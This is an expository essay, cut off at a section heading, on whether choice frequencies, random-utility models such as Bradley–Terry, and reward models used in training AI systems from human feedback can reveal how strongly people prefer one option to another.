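# Inferring how strongly people prefer things from choice frequencies, response times and reward models

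## What preference intensity is and why one choice does not show it

Preference intensity, or strength of preference, is how much more a person wants one option than another. A diner who orders soup instead of salad may care a lot about the difference or hardly at all, but the order is the same in either case. Economists and philosophers have argued since the early twentieth century over whether anyone can measure intensity, and some have doubted that a preference contains anything beyond a ranking. The question now matters in practice because AI developers train their systems on human choices between pairs of answers and turn those choices into numerical scores.

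Intensity matters to any decision that trades one person's loss against another's gain. If two people prefer the same house, Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, would give it to the one who prefers it more strongly. Intensity also matters when one large improvement competes with several small ones, because simply counting improvements favours the small ones however little they are worth.

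### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists represent preferences by numbers called utilities, giving higher numbers to options a person prefers more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose that Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities of 0, 1 and 10. Bangkok is then slightly better than Amsterdam, and Cardiff is much better than both. If the utilities are instead 0, 9 and 10, the ranking is the same, but Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff and Amsterdam is much worse than both.

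These states of mind are very different, but they lead to the same choices. Under either set of numbers, the traveller chooses Bangkok over Amsterdam, and chooses Cardiff when offered Bangkok and Cardiff or all three cities. No other menu of sure options separates the two cases either, so an observer who recorded a choice from every such menu still could not tell which set of numbers described the traveller.

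An increasing transformation is any rule *f* for which *f*(*a*) exceeds *f*(*b*) exactly when *a* exceeds *b*. A person who picks the option with the highest utility *u* therefore also picks the option with the highest *f*(*u*), whatever the menu. For example, the rule that sends 0 to 0, 1 to 9 and 10 to 10 is increasing, and it turns the first traveller's utilities into the second's. Utility is ordinal when it carries only a ranking, so any increasing transformation of it represents the person's preferences equally well. For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility exists as long as the person can compare every pair and the comparisons are transitive, so that someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam also ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam.

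Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, so arithmetic on them is not meaningful. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares two pairs of outcomes, one with ordinal utilities of 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But the 5 only marks its outcome as the highest ranked, so 10 could replace it. The second pair would then have the higher average, 5 against 3, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

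A ranking contains some information about differences, which economists often overlook. The step from Amsterdam to Cardiff includes the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok, so it must be at least as large under every increasing transformation. The two steps are 10 and 1 for one traveller, and 10 and 9 for the other. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, worked out how often a ranking settles such comparisons. With four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the question is whether the preference for *a* over *b* is larger than the preference for *c* over *d*, counting a step downwards as negative. In two thirds of the 24 possible rankings, the ranking settles this because one step contains the other or because one is a gain and the other a loss. In the remaining third, both steps go in the same direction and neither contains the other, so the ranking leaves the comparison open. These are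 the cases where people most want an answer, such as whether Bangkok improves on Amsterdam by more than Cardiff improves on Bangkok.

Cardinal utility can distinguish such cases because differences between utilities can be compared. Only the zero and unit are arbitrary, so the permitted changes are positive affine transformations, which multiply all of a person's utilities by one positive number and add a constant: *u*′ = *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind. The gap between 41°C and 43°C equals the gap between 27°C and 29°C, and the two gaps are still equal in Fahrenheit. Doubling the second traveller's utilities and adding 5 gives 5, 23 and 25, and the step up to Bangkok is still nine times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. No positive affine transformation turns 0, 1, 10 into 0, 9, 10, because keeping 0 and 10 in place requires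 *a* to be 1 and *b* to be 0, which leaves the 1 unchanged.

Cardinal utilities alone can't be compared between people, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. Two travellers might both have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Utilitarians, who add up utilities across people, need a further assumption that puts those utilities on one scale.

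### Three claims inside ordinalism

Nineteenth-century economists mostly thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, so the idea of preference intensity posed no problem for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early 1900s that economists had no accurate way to measure this quantity and should restrict themselves to rankings. In 1934, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen went further and proposed excluding cardinal utility from economics altogether. In 1938, Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. The programme succeeded partly because a ranking turned out to be enough for the theory of consumer demand.

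Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call the resulting doctrine ordinalism and divide it into three tenets:

- Utility only represents preference. It is not an amount of pleasure or of anything else.
- Preference only ranks the options.
- Choice only informs an observer of that ranking.

A utility function that only represents preferences need not be ordinal. Economists often argue that it must be, but this follows only if preference is nothing more than a ranking. People may also be able to order the differences between options. For example, someone might prefer hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than they prefer tea to herbal tea. A utility function that faithfully represented this person's preferences would have to represent those differences too. Believing in preference intensity therefore doesn't require believing that utility is pleasure.

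Dropping the idea that preferences only rank options allows them to have intensity, but does not make that intensity observable. The economist Oskar Lange dropped this idea in 1934, when he proposed that people can compare the change from one option to another with another such change. He and his followers thought that only introspection could supply these comparisons. A year later, Allen wrote that acts of choice could not express Lange's new assumption, so economists would have to examine their own experience or ask other people about theirs.

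Inferring intensity from choices requires rejecting both the claim that preferences are only rankings and the claim that choices reveal only rankings. Anyone who rejects the second claim must also reject the first, because if preferences were only rankings, choices could reveal nothing more. The philosopher Patrick Suppes rejected both, and a thought experiment he published with Muriel Winet shows what a choice that reveals intensity might look like.

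Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, imagine a housewife who owns none of six household appliances of about the same price. The experimenter gives her two at random, say a toaster and a waxer, and then offers her one of two swaps: the toaster for a waffle iron, or the waxer for a blender. If she gives up the toaster, she ends with a waffle iron and a waxer. If she gives up the waxer, she ends with a toaster and a blender. Preferring the first outcome means that

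*u*(waffle iron) + *u*(waxer) > *u*(toaster) + *u*(blender),

which rearranges to

*u*(waffle iron) − *u*(toaster) > *u*(blender) − *u*(waxer).

She has compared two differences in utility by making this choice. Enough such choices determine her utilities up to a positive affine transformation, provided the set of options contains a midpoint between any two.

The two lines above are valid only if each appliance is worth the same to her whatever else she owns, so that a waffle iron does not lose some of its value because there is already a toaster on the counter. Suppes and Winet were aware of this assumption and thought that experiments could test it. Baccelli and Mongin note that ten years later Suppes and the psychologist Duncan Luce wrote that they knew of no experiment that had applied the method. The method also depends on an experimenter building the options so that choosing between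 them compares one difference in preference directly with another. An ordinary choice, such as a shopper picking the waffle iron over the toaster, does not make that comparison.

Baccelli and Mongin accept the swaps as a legitimate way to infer intensity from choice. They are much more doubtful about choice frequencies, which Suppes had also hoped to use. A theorem can derive utility differences from frequencies, but its axioms concern only the frequencies and don't justify interpreting those differences as strength of preference. They add that theorists developed models of random choice for people who have no settled ranking or who make mistakes in acting on one, and that it would be strange to assume such people have a precise ordering of differences. This objection is serious, though perhaps not fatal. It means that any inference from behaviour to intensity requires an assumption about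 how intensity affects behaviour, and that this assumption requires separate evidence.

### Three sources of data

Gerasimou lists observations that might reveal which of two preferences is more intense. Some come from asking people, such as survey ratings or the amount of money they would pay for one option over another. Others come from observing people, such as how often and how fast they choose an option, how much effort they put into getting it, and their brain activity meanwhile. Three kinds of data have attracted particular attention because they don't require asking people how strong their preferences are.

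The oldest evidence of preference intensity comes from repeated choices. A person who faces the same two options many times does not always choose the same one, and it is natural to suppose that someone who picks Cardiff over Bangkok 95 times in 100 prefers it more strongly than someone who picks it 55 times. Response times add information to each choice. People tend to hesitate between options they value almost equally, so a quick choice may be a sign of a strong preference. Reward models are neural networks that learn from human comparisons to give each answer of an AI system a numerical score, and the gap between two scores seems to measure intensity directly. Choices between lotteries also yield a cardinal utility, but it is disputed whether this measures intensity, since a person's attitude to risk also affects these choices.

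### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers use it because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tact or clarity, are hard to specify in advance, and because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard procedure. It has three steps, which start from a language model that developers have already trained to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people.

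1. **People compare answers.** An annotator sees a question with two answers and marks the better one. In an example from the survey, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers this second answer.
2. **Developers fit a reward model.** They typically take a language model, remove its final layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the answers people rejected. The usual rule for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability of choice.
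3. **The AI system learns to score well.** It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the original model discourages the system from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Only differences between scores affect the fit. Adding 5 to every answer's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the zero of a reward model is as arbitrary as the zero of a cardinal utility. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is no longer the only step after a language model's initial training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one component alongside instruction tuning and a newer form of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers. The method remains central where people's preferences are the standard of success.

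Intensity matters in the third step. The system learns to maximise its average score over many questions, and an average depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. An annotator's mark doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two candidate models and three questions. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B is better by 0.2 units on each of the other two. The comparison data counts each improvement as a single "win", so B leads by two to one, although A is far more valuable.

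Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such rankings can pick the most preferred model in every case. If the medical question in the example were trivial and A's improvement were worth only 0.1 units, B would be the better model, but the data would be the same. A method that receives the same data and the same two candidates must treat both situations alike, so it will be wrong in one of them. The proof concerns the preferences of a single party, the developer, so it does not depend on disagreement between people.

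Such trade-offs arise in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a training run with direct preference optimisation, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance improved overall, but the model did worse on 27% of the examples than it had at the start. There was no data on whether the gains on other examples outweighed these losses.

The proof applies only if a person would make the same choice every time they compared the same two options. Real people waver, and they may waver more when they care less. If so, the frequency of a choice contains information about the strength of a preference that a single choice lacks. Reward models rely on this possibility, even though, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, a typical dataset contains only one comparison for any given pair of answers and so no frequency for that pair.

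## From choice frequencies to utility differences

People often choose differently when they face the same choice again. Ryan's *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (2015) describes an experiment in which 24 people faced the same 28 choices between lotteries on three consecutive days. Inconsistent answers were common, even though participants could say they were indifferent. According to Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory*, people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices whether they choose again minutes or days later.

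To infer intensity from such reversals, an observer first counts how often a person makes each choice. Suppose a traveller picks Cardiff over Bangkok 80 times in 100. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and their natural logarithm, called the log-odds, is 1.39. The observer then takes 1.39 as the difference in utility between the two cities. This step needs a theory of why someone who prefers Cardiff sometimes picks Bangkok.

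### Utility plus noise

Random-utility models supply such a theory. Each time the person chooses, an option *x* has a momentary value of *u*(*x*) + *kε*(*x*). Here *u*(*x*) is a fixed utility, *ε*(*x*) is a fresh random draw, and *k* is the noise scale, which sets how large the random part is. The person picks the option with the higher momentary value, so they pick *x* over *y* when

*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) > *k*[*ε*(*y*) − *ε*(*x*)].

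The larger the gap in utility, the less often noise overturns it. How much less often depends on the distribution of the noise.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed normal, bell-shaped noise in 1927. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, which gives

*P*(*x*, *y*) = Φ([*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)] / *k*√2),

where *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of choosing *x* over *y*, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below *z*.

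The Bradley–Terry model follows from a slightly lopsided distribution, the Gumbel, in which a draw falls below *t* with probability exp(−exp(−*t*)). If *ε* has this distribution, exp(−*ε*) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per minute on average. Choosing the option with the highest *u*/*k* + *ε* is the same as choosing the one with the smallest exp(−*u*/*k*) × exp(−*ε*), which is the shortest wait after shrinking each wait by the factor exp(−*u*/*k*). Shrinking the waits in this way makes the event happen exp(*u*/*k*) times per minute. When two such events race, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. Therefore

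*P*(*x*, *y*) = exp(*u*(*x*)/*k*) / [exp(*u*(*x*)/*k*) + exp(*u*(*y*)/*k*)].

Dividing this by *P*(*y*, *x*) and taking logarithms leaves

log-odds of *x* over *y* = [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)] / *k*.

This formula turns frequencies into utility differences. The quantity exp(*u*(*x*)/*k*) is often called the strength of *x*, so a person chooses each option in proportion to its strength. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, who wrote of "playing strengths", and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. The race works the same way with more than two options, so the probability of choosing *x* from a menu is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on the menu. This is Duncan Luce's formula, which he derived from independence from irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option does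 not change the relative odds of choosing the others.

The difference between two Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has fatter tails. Which of the two an observer assumes hardly matters for moderate choice frequencies, but the more lopsided the choices, the more the inferred intensity depends on this assumption about rare events. If one unit is the utility difference that produces a 75% choice frequency, a 90% frequency implies a difference of 2.0 units with logistic noise and 1.9 with normal noise. For a 99% frequency the differences are 4.2 and 3.4 units, and for 99.9% they are 6.3 and 4.6.

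### A worked example

Suppose the traveller compares each pair of cities 100 times and picks Bangkok over Amsterdam 60 times, Cardiff over Bangkok 80 times and Cardiff over Amsterdam 90 times. The log-odds are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20. If these were exact utility differences (in units of *k*), the first two would add up to the third, but they add up to only 1.79.

Each city gets only one score, so the fit has to be a compromise. The scores are usually chosen by maximum likelihood, which means they make the observed choices as probable as possible. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are the scores for which each city's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, here 50 for Amsterdam, 80 for Bangkok and 170 for Cardiff. With Amsterdam's score set to zero, Bangkok's is 0.49 and Cardiff's is 2.00.

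| Pair | Choices out of 100 | Log-odds | Fitted difference | Fitted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok over Amsterdam | 60 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Cardiff over Bangkok | 80 | 1.39 | 1.51 | 82% |
| Cardiff over Amsterdam | 90 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 88% |

The fitted frequencies differ from the observed ones by about two percentage points, well within what chance would produce in samples of this size. The utility difference between Bangkok and Cardiff is about three times the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok, which the ranking alone does not show.

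The scores could also have failed to fit the data, because there are three frequencies but only two free scores (Amsterdam's is arbitrarily set to zero). With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 frequencies and *n* − 1 free scores, so with ten options, nine free scores have to fit 45 frequencies.

### What each assumption identifies

The factor of three rests on an assumption about noise that nobody can observe directly. Weaker assumptions leave less of it standing.

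| Assumption about the noise | What the frequencies determine |
|---|---|
| Known shape and known size | Utility differences, leaving only the zero arbitrary |
| Known shape, unknown size | Ratios of utility differences, leaving the zero and unit arbitrary |
| Unknown shape, but frequency is the same increasing function of the utility difference for every pair | The same ratios if the options are rich enough, otherwise only some comparisons of size |
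| Symmetric around zero, but possibly different for each pair | Which option of a pair has the higher average utility |
| Any noise that averages zero | How often each option comes out ahead, and nothing about average utility |

**Known shape.** The fitted scores are utilities divided by *k*. If *k* were 2, the traveller's two steps would be 0.97 and 3.02 instead of 0.49 and 1.51. Software normally sets *k* to 1, but only by convention. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, points out that multiplying all utilities and all noise by the same positive number changes no choice probability. It also leaves the ratio of the two steps unchanged. In this example, the ratio barely depends on the type of noise. It is about 3.1 with logistic noise and 3.0 with normal noise. The ratio is enough to give one person a cardinal utility, but not to compare people, who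 may differ in *k*.

**An unknown common function.** An observer may be unwilling to say whether noise is normal, logistic or something else, but still believe that larger utility differences always produce higher frequencies. For any four options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, this means that

*P*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *P*(*c*, *d*) exactly when *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*).

The inequality on the right rearranges to *u*(*a*) − *u*(*c*) ≥ *u*(*b*) − *u*(*d*). So if *P*(*a*, *b*) is at least *P*(*c*, *d*), then *P*(*a*, *c*) is at least *P*(*b*, *d*). Davidson and Marschak (1958) call this the quadruple condition in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. It involves only frequencies, so an experimenter can check it without knowing any utilities.

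Choice frequencies can look orderly and still violate the quadruple condition. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs a case in which a person chooses the better option with probability ½ + ½*x*²(*x* − *y*), where *x* is the value of the better option and *y* that of the worse. Suppose four options have values of 1, ⅞, ½ and 0. The person chooses the first over the second 56% of the time, and the third over the fourth equally often. The quadruple condition then requires the person to choose the first over the third as often as the second over the fourth. The actual figures are 75% and 83%, so no assignment of utilities can make these frequencies depend on utility differences alone.

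In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, Debreu (1958) proved that the quadruple condition is sufficient for a utility of this kind when the set of options is rich enough. As Ryan states the requirement, if someone chooses *a* over *b* at least 70% of the time and *a* over *c* at most 70% of the time, there must be an option *e* over which they choose *a* exactly 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The resulting utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so the observer gets cardinal utility without assuming a particular shape for the noise.

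The three cities show why richness matters. If we know only the frequencies 60%, 80% and 90%, and not the function that relates them to utility differences, we can conclude only that the step in utility from Bangkok to Cardiff is larger than the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok. Bangkok could be anywhere between Amsterdam and the halfway point to Cardiff. Now add Dublin and Edinburgh, and suppose that the traveller picks Dublin over Bangkok, Edinburgh over Dublin and Cardiff over Edinburgh 60 times in 100 each. Equal frequencies mean equal differences, whatever the function is, so each of these three steps is the same size as the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok. The step from Bangkok to Cardiff is therefore exactly three times as large. Real cities are unlikely to be spaced this evenly, but an experimenter can space amounts of money or lotteries evenly by adjusting a prize a penny at a time.

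Choice frequencies can be used to measure utility differences only when a person doesn't always choose the same option. Davidson and Marschak quote an adage from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". A person who always takes six cents over five, and always takes a large sum over nothing, makes both choices equally often but does not value the two improvements equally.

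**Noise of any kind.** Suppose a commuter cycles on 80 days out of 100 and takes the bus on the other 20. Cycling is better by 1 unit of utility on the 80 days, but worse by 9 on the other 20, when it rains heavily. The average difference is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the bus is better on average. In a random utility model, the fixed difference is −1, and the noise is +2 with probability 0.8 and −8 with probability 0.2. This noise averages zero but is heavily skewed. An observer who knew nothing about the weather and fitted a Bradley–Terry model would estimate a difference of 1.39 in favour of cycling, even though a commuter who had to choose one way of travelling for the whole year would be better off taking the bus.

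*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves that, without an assumption about the shape of the noise, choosing *x* more than half the time does not establish that *x* has the higher utility. The momentary difference between two options has some distribution, and, as Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) describe in *Time is Knowledge*, choice frequencies identify only how much of that distribution lies on each side of zero. They do not identify how far it extends from zero, so they cannot identify its mean. If we assume symmetric noise, we can infer the direction of the preference, but still not its size.

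Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that skewed noise arises naturally in some models in current use, such as those in which a person's attitude to risk varies from one choice to the next. They also cite a study by David Buschena and David Zilberman whose conclusion depended on the noise assumption. The data favoured alternatives to the standard theory of choice under risk when the size of the noise was held constant, but the standard theory did just as well when it was free to vary.

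### Whether frequency measures intensity

Even if the noise is well behaved and the model fits, it is still unclear what the differences between its scores measure.

The argument that choice frequencies reflect strength of preference begins with perception. People asked which of two lights is brighter answer correctly more often when the difference in brightness is larger, which is one of the most robust findings in psychology. In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found the same pattern in decisions about bets. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain, Mosteller and Nogee assumed that a person was indifferent to the bets they accepted about half the time, and used those bets to calculate the person's utility for different amounts of money. In the remaining bets, which were not used in the calculation and so provided a test, people chose the option with higher utility more often when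 the gap in utility was larger. This is decent evidence that choice frequency tracks a quantity that can also be inferred from other choices. However, the utilities were calculated from risky choices, so they may partly reflect how people feel about risk.

The main rival interpretation is that frequency measures how easily people can tell which option is better. Benkert and colleagues use an example that the psychologist Amos Tversky discussed in 1972. Almost everyone would choose a trip to Paris plus one dollar over the same trip without the dollar, but many of them would waver between Paris and Rome. If someone takes the dollar 99% of the time (log-odds of 4.6) and splits evenly between Paris and Rome (log-odds of zero), the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome 99% of the time. In reality, the extra dollar would hardly affect their choice between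 the cities. They take it so reliably when both trips are to Paris because that comparison is easy, not because they care much about a dollar.

The statistician Leonard Savage had made a similar objection in a letter to Luce, which Baccelli and Mongin recount. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a sophisticated bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he never hesitates to choose the sophisticated bicycle over the ordinary one. If he chooses the option he leans towards 52% of the time, each utility difference is 0.08. The two add up to 0.16, so the model predicts that he will choose the better bicycle only 54% of the time. Luce and Suppes discussed the objection at length and admitted that they could not fully answer it.

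A defender can reply that similar options share their noise. If the boy's enthusiasm for cycling varies from day to day, it raises or lowers the value of both bicycles together and cancels out when he compares them, so even a small difference in quality decides his choice. This explanation seems reasonable, but it gives up the assumption that the noise is the same size for every pair, which the inference relied on. Without that assumption, a high frequency may come from a large utility difference or from little noise, and we cannot tell which from the frequency alone.

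Another rival interpretation is that frequency measures how often tastes change. Batley notes that Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block introduced random utility around 1960 as a theory of a person whose ranking varies from one occasion to the next. In Batley's example, a person chooses five times among options L, M and N. L always has a utility of 3 and M always has 2, while N has 1 on three occasions and 4 on the other two, so the person picks L three times and N twice. Squaring every utility gives 9 for L, 4 for M, and 1 or 16 for N, but all five choices stay the same. L's 60% frequency therefore shows how often L ranked first but not how far its utility exceeded the others.

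Batley accepts that the models economists fit in practice have cardinal utilities, because they add noise of a fixed distribution to a fixed utility. He regards this as a convenience that is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions from it that depend on more than a ranking. Some common conclusions meet this condition, such as a transport planner's estimate of how much money travellers would give up for a shorter journey, which is the same on any utility scale. But a standard estimate of how much consumers lose from a price rise depends on more than the ranking, since squaring the utilities would change it.

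Batley is right that randomness alone does not create cardinal utility. It comes from the added assumption that noise has the same size everywhere on the scale, so that it can serve as the unit of measurement. Squaring breaks this assumption, because N's swing from 1 to 4 becomes a swing from 1 to 16. Debreu's theorem makes the assumption testable, which is an advance on simply asserting it. But a person could pass the test and still have frequencies that reflect changing tastes instead of intensity. When the data consist of single choices by many people, an 80% frequency might also mean that four people in five firmly prefer Cardiff and the fifth firmly prefers Bangkok.

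Passing the test also doesn't show which scale measures intensity. The Bradley–Terry model fits the traveller's choices equally well with scores of 0, 0.49 and 2.00, whose differences determine the frequencies, or with strengths of 1, 1.63 and 7.38, whose ratios determine them. The step from Bangkok to Cardiff is three times the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok on the first scale and nine times on the second. Baccelli and Mongin observe that representations of this kind are unique only once someone has decided to express them as differences, and choice frequencies provide no basis for that decision.

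They also object to Suppes's use of choice frequencies because wavering choices do not guarantee that a person has even an ordinal utility, so they find it paradoxical to extract a cardinal one. They think it unclear, too, whether Suppes himself took frequencies to show differences in preference. *Behavioristic Foundations of Utility* (Suppes, 1961) derived choice probabilities from a theory of learning in which rewards gradually condition a person's responses. On that account, a frequency might reflect past rewards as much as the present strength of a person's feeling.

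Baccelli and Mongin's objection is convincing for people who have no settled preferences. It is less convincing for people who have settled preferences but perceive the value of each option imprecisely, as they would the brightness of lights. For them, the difference in utility causes the choice frequency, so it makes sense to infer the difference from the frequency. The inference should be most reliable among pairs of options that are about equally hard to compare, which excludes the examples of the extra dollar and the boy's two bicycles.

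## How a person's inconsistency is mistaken for weak preference

Suppose that two flatmates, Ann and Ben, often choose between curry and pasta for dinner, and that each picks curry 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1 for both of them, so in the Bradley–Terry model

[*u*(curry) − *u*(pasta)] / *k* = 1.

Ann's utility difference is 1, and so is her noise scale *k*. Ben's utility difference is 10, but his *k* is also 10, perhaps because he usually decides while talking on the phone. If we assume for now that they share a unit of utility, Ben cares ten times as much as Ann. An observer who sets *k* to 1 for both, as software does by default, will conclude that they care equally about dinner. If the flatmates then chose their menu by adding up these estimates, Ben's preference would count for a tenth of what it should. Some bargaining solutions would avoid this error because they don't depend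 on the unit of utility.

We can infer only the utility difference divided by the noise scale *k* from a person's choices. If Ben's utilities and noise scale are both ten times Ann's, the tens cancel and every choice probability is the same for both.

More data of the same kind can't separate them. After 100 dinners, the 95% margin of error on Ben's log-odds is about 0.44, and after 10,000 it is about 0.04. By then the observer is almost certain that the ratio is 1, but both 1/1 and 10/10 equal 1. Adding dishes doesn't help, because each new dish has an unknown utility of its own, which could also be ten times larger. Asking the same question twice to measure noise directly can't distinguish the flatmates either, because each gives the same answer both times with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%.

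We can still infer the ratio between two of one person's utility differences, as we did for the traveller's cities, but only if that person's *k* is constant. Suppose Ben picks pasta over soup 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.5. If his *k* is constant, his preference for curry over pasta is twice as strong as his preference for pasta over soup. But if he compares pasta with soup late at night, when his *k* is 20, log-odds of 0.5 correspond to a utility difference of 10, and the two preferences are equally strong. His choices could also be noisier for one pair because that comparison is harder.

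### Comparing groups

Economists who study travel, marketing and health have struggled with this problem for decades. In their experiments, people choose between options with several attributes, such as two routes with different travel times and costs. The economists then fit a logit model, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a weighted sum of the attributes. Each estimated weight is the true weight divided by *k*, so a noisy group seems to care less about every attribute.

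In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to compare two groups despite this. Researchers first test whether one group's estimated weights are a multiple of the other's. If not, the groups differ in more than noise. If so, researchers then test whether the multiple differs from 1. Suppose one group's weights are −0.04 per minute and −0.06 per krone, and the other's are −0.08 and −0.12. The multiple of 2 would mean the first group is twice as noisy, if both groups have the same utilities. But the second group might instead be equally noisy and care twice as much about both time and money.

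Many researchers avoid the question by comparing only ratios. *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences* describes a British experiment on newborn screening, in which some people watched an animation about the programme and others read a leaflet. The researchers expected the animation to improve understanding and so reduce noise. They therefore compared how much of one attribute people would trade for another, because *k* cancels from these ratios. This is a sound way to test whether the two groups make the same trade-offs, but it can't show which group cares more.

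### Whether a model can separate noise from taste

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tried to estimate how much noise varies between individuals. In their model, the weights of person *n* are

*σₙβ* + [*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*σₙ*]*ηₙ*.

Here *β* is the average set of weights and *ηₙ* is the person's deviation from it, normally distributed across people. The multiplier *σₙ* corresponds to 1/*k*. It is always positive, averages 1 across people, and scales all the weights in *β* up or down together for each person. *γ*, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much *σₙ* also scales the personal deviations.

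They fitted this model and several simpler ones to ten data sets on choices of medical tests, mobile phones, pizza deliveries, holidays and charge cards. In all ten, a model with the multiplier did best on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. In a data set on genetic testing, the estimates implied that someone at the 90th percentile of *σₙ* had weights 57% above average, and someone at the 10th percentile had weights 46% below. The first person's weights were therefore nearly three times as large as the second's.

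In one of the pizza experiments, 328 participants each made 32 choices. Twenty-four always took the pizza with fresher ingredients and 27 always took the cheaper one, whatever else was on offer. Many others chose so erratically that a coin toss predicted their choices better than a standard model with normally distributed tastes. The multiplier improved the fit for both extremes by giving consistent people large weights and erratic people small ones.

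A person who chooses pizzas almost at random may be careless, or may have no strong preference about toppings. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in noise is observationally equivalent to scaling all of a person's weights up or down. It is therefore unclear whether the model can be used to estimate how much of the variation between people comes from each source.

Hess and Rose (2012) argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that differences in people's multipliers can't be separated from differences in their tastes. The data contain information only about how the product of the two is distributed across people. Splitting this product into two random parts makes its distribution more flexible, which may improve the model's fit even if everyone is equally noisy.

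The test used 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between two routes differing in travel time and cost. With normally distributed tastes, adding a separate noise multiplier greatly improved the fit. When both tastes and noise were lognormal, the multiplier added no flexibility, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. The table gives the log-likelihoods, where higher (less negative) values mean a better fit.

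| Distribution of tastes | Without noise multiplier | With noise multiplier | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

The improvement almost vanished, and Hess and Rose attribute what remained to simulation error. The lognormal model without a noise multiplier also fitted better than the normal model with one. Most of the apparent evidence for differences in noise was therefore evidence that tastes were not normally distributed.

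The choice of assumption can also distort ratios. Hess and Rose estimated the value of an hour's travel time at about 38 kroner in a model with no variation between people, but at less than 9 kroner when they attributed all variation between people to noise.

*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) finds that no model in common use, including those that sort people into discrete types, can separate differences in how consistently people choose from other causes of correlation between their preferences. Suppose that people who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, and that the estimated correlation between the weights on these two incentives is 0.3. The correlation rises if some people like both incentives, and falls if others hate borrowing and want rebates instead. Differences in consistency also raise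 it, because they shrink or stretch both of a person's estimated weights together. Researchers can estimate the total correlation, but not how much each cause contributes to it.

Their argument is convincing about what choices can identify, but neither paper denies that people differ in noise.

Even if one person's estimated weights were exactly double another's on every attribute of a pizza, that would not show whether the first person was half as noisy or cared twice as much about pizza.

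### Why some people are noisier than others

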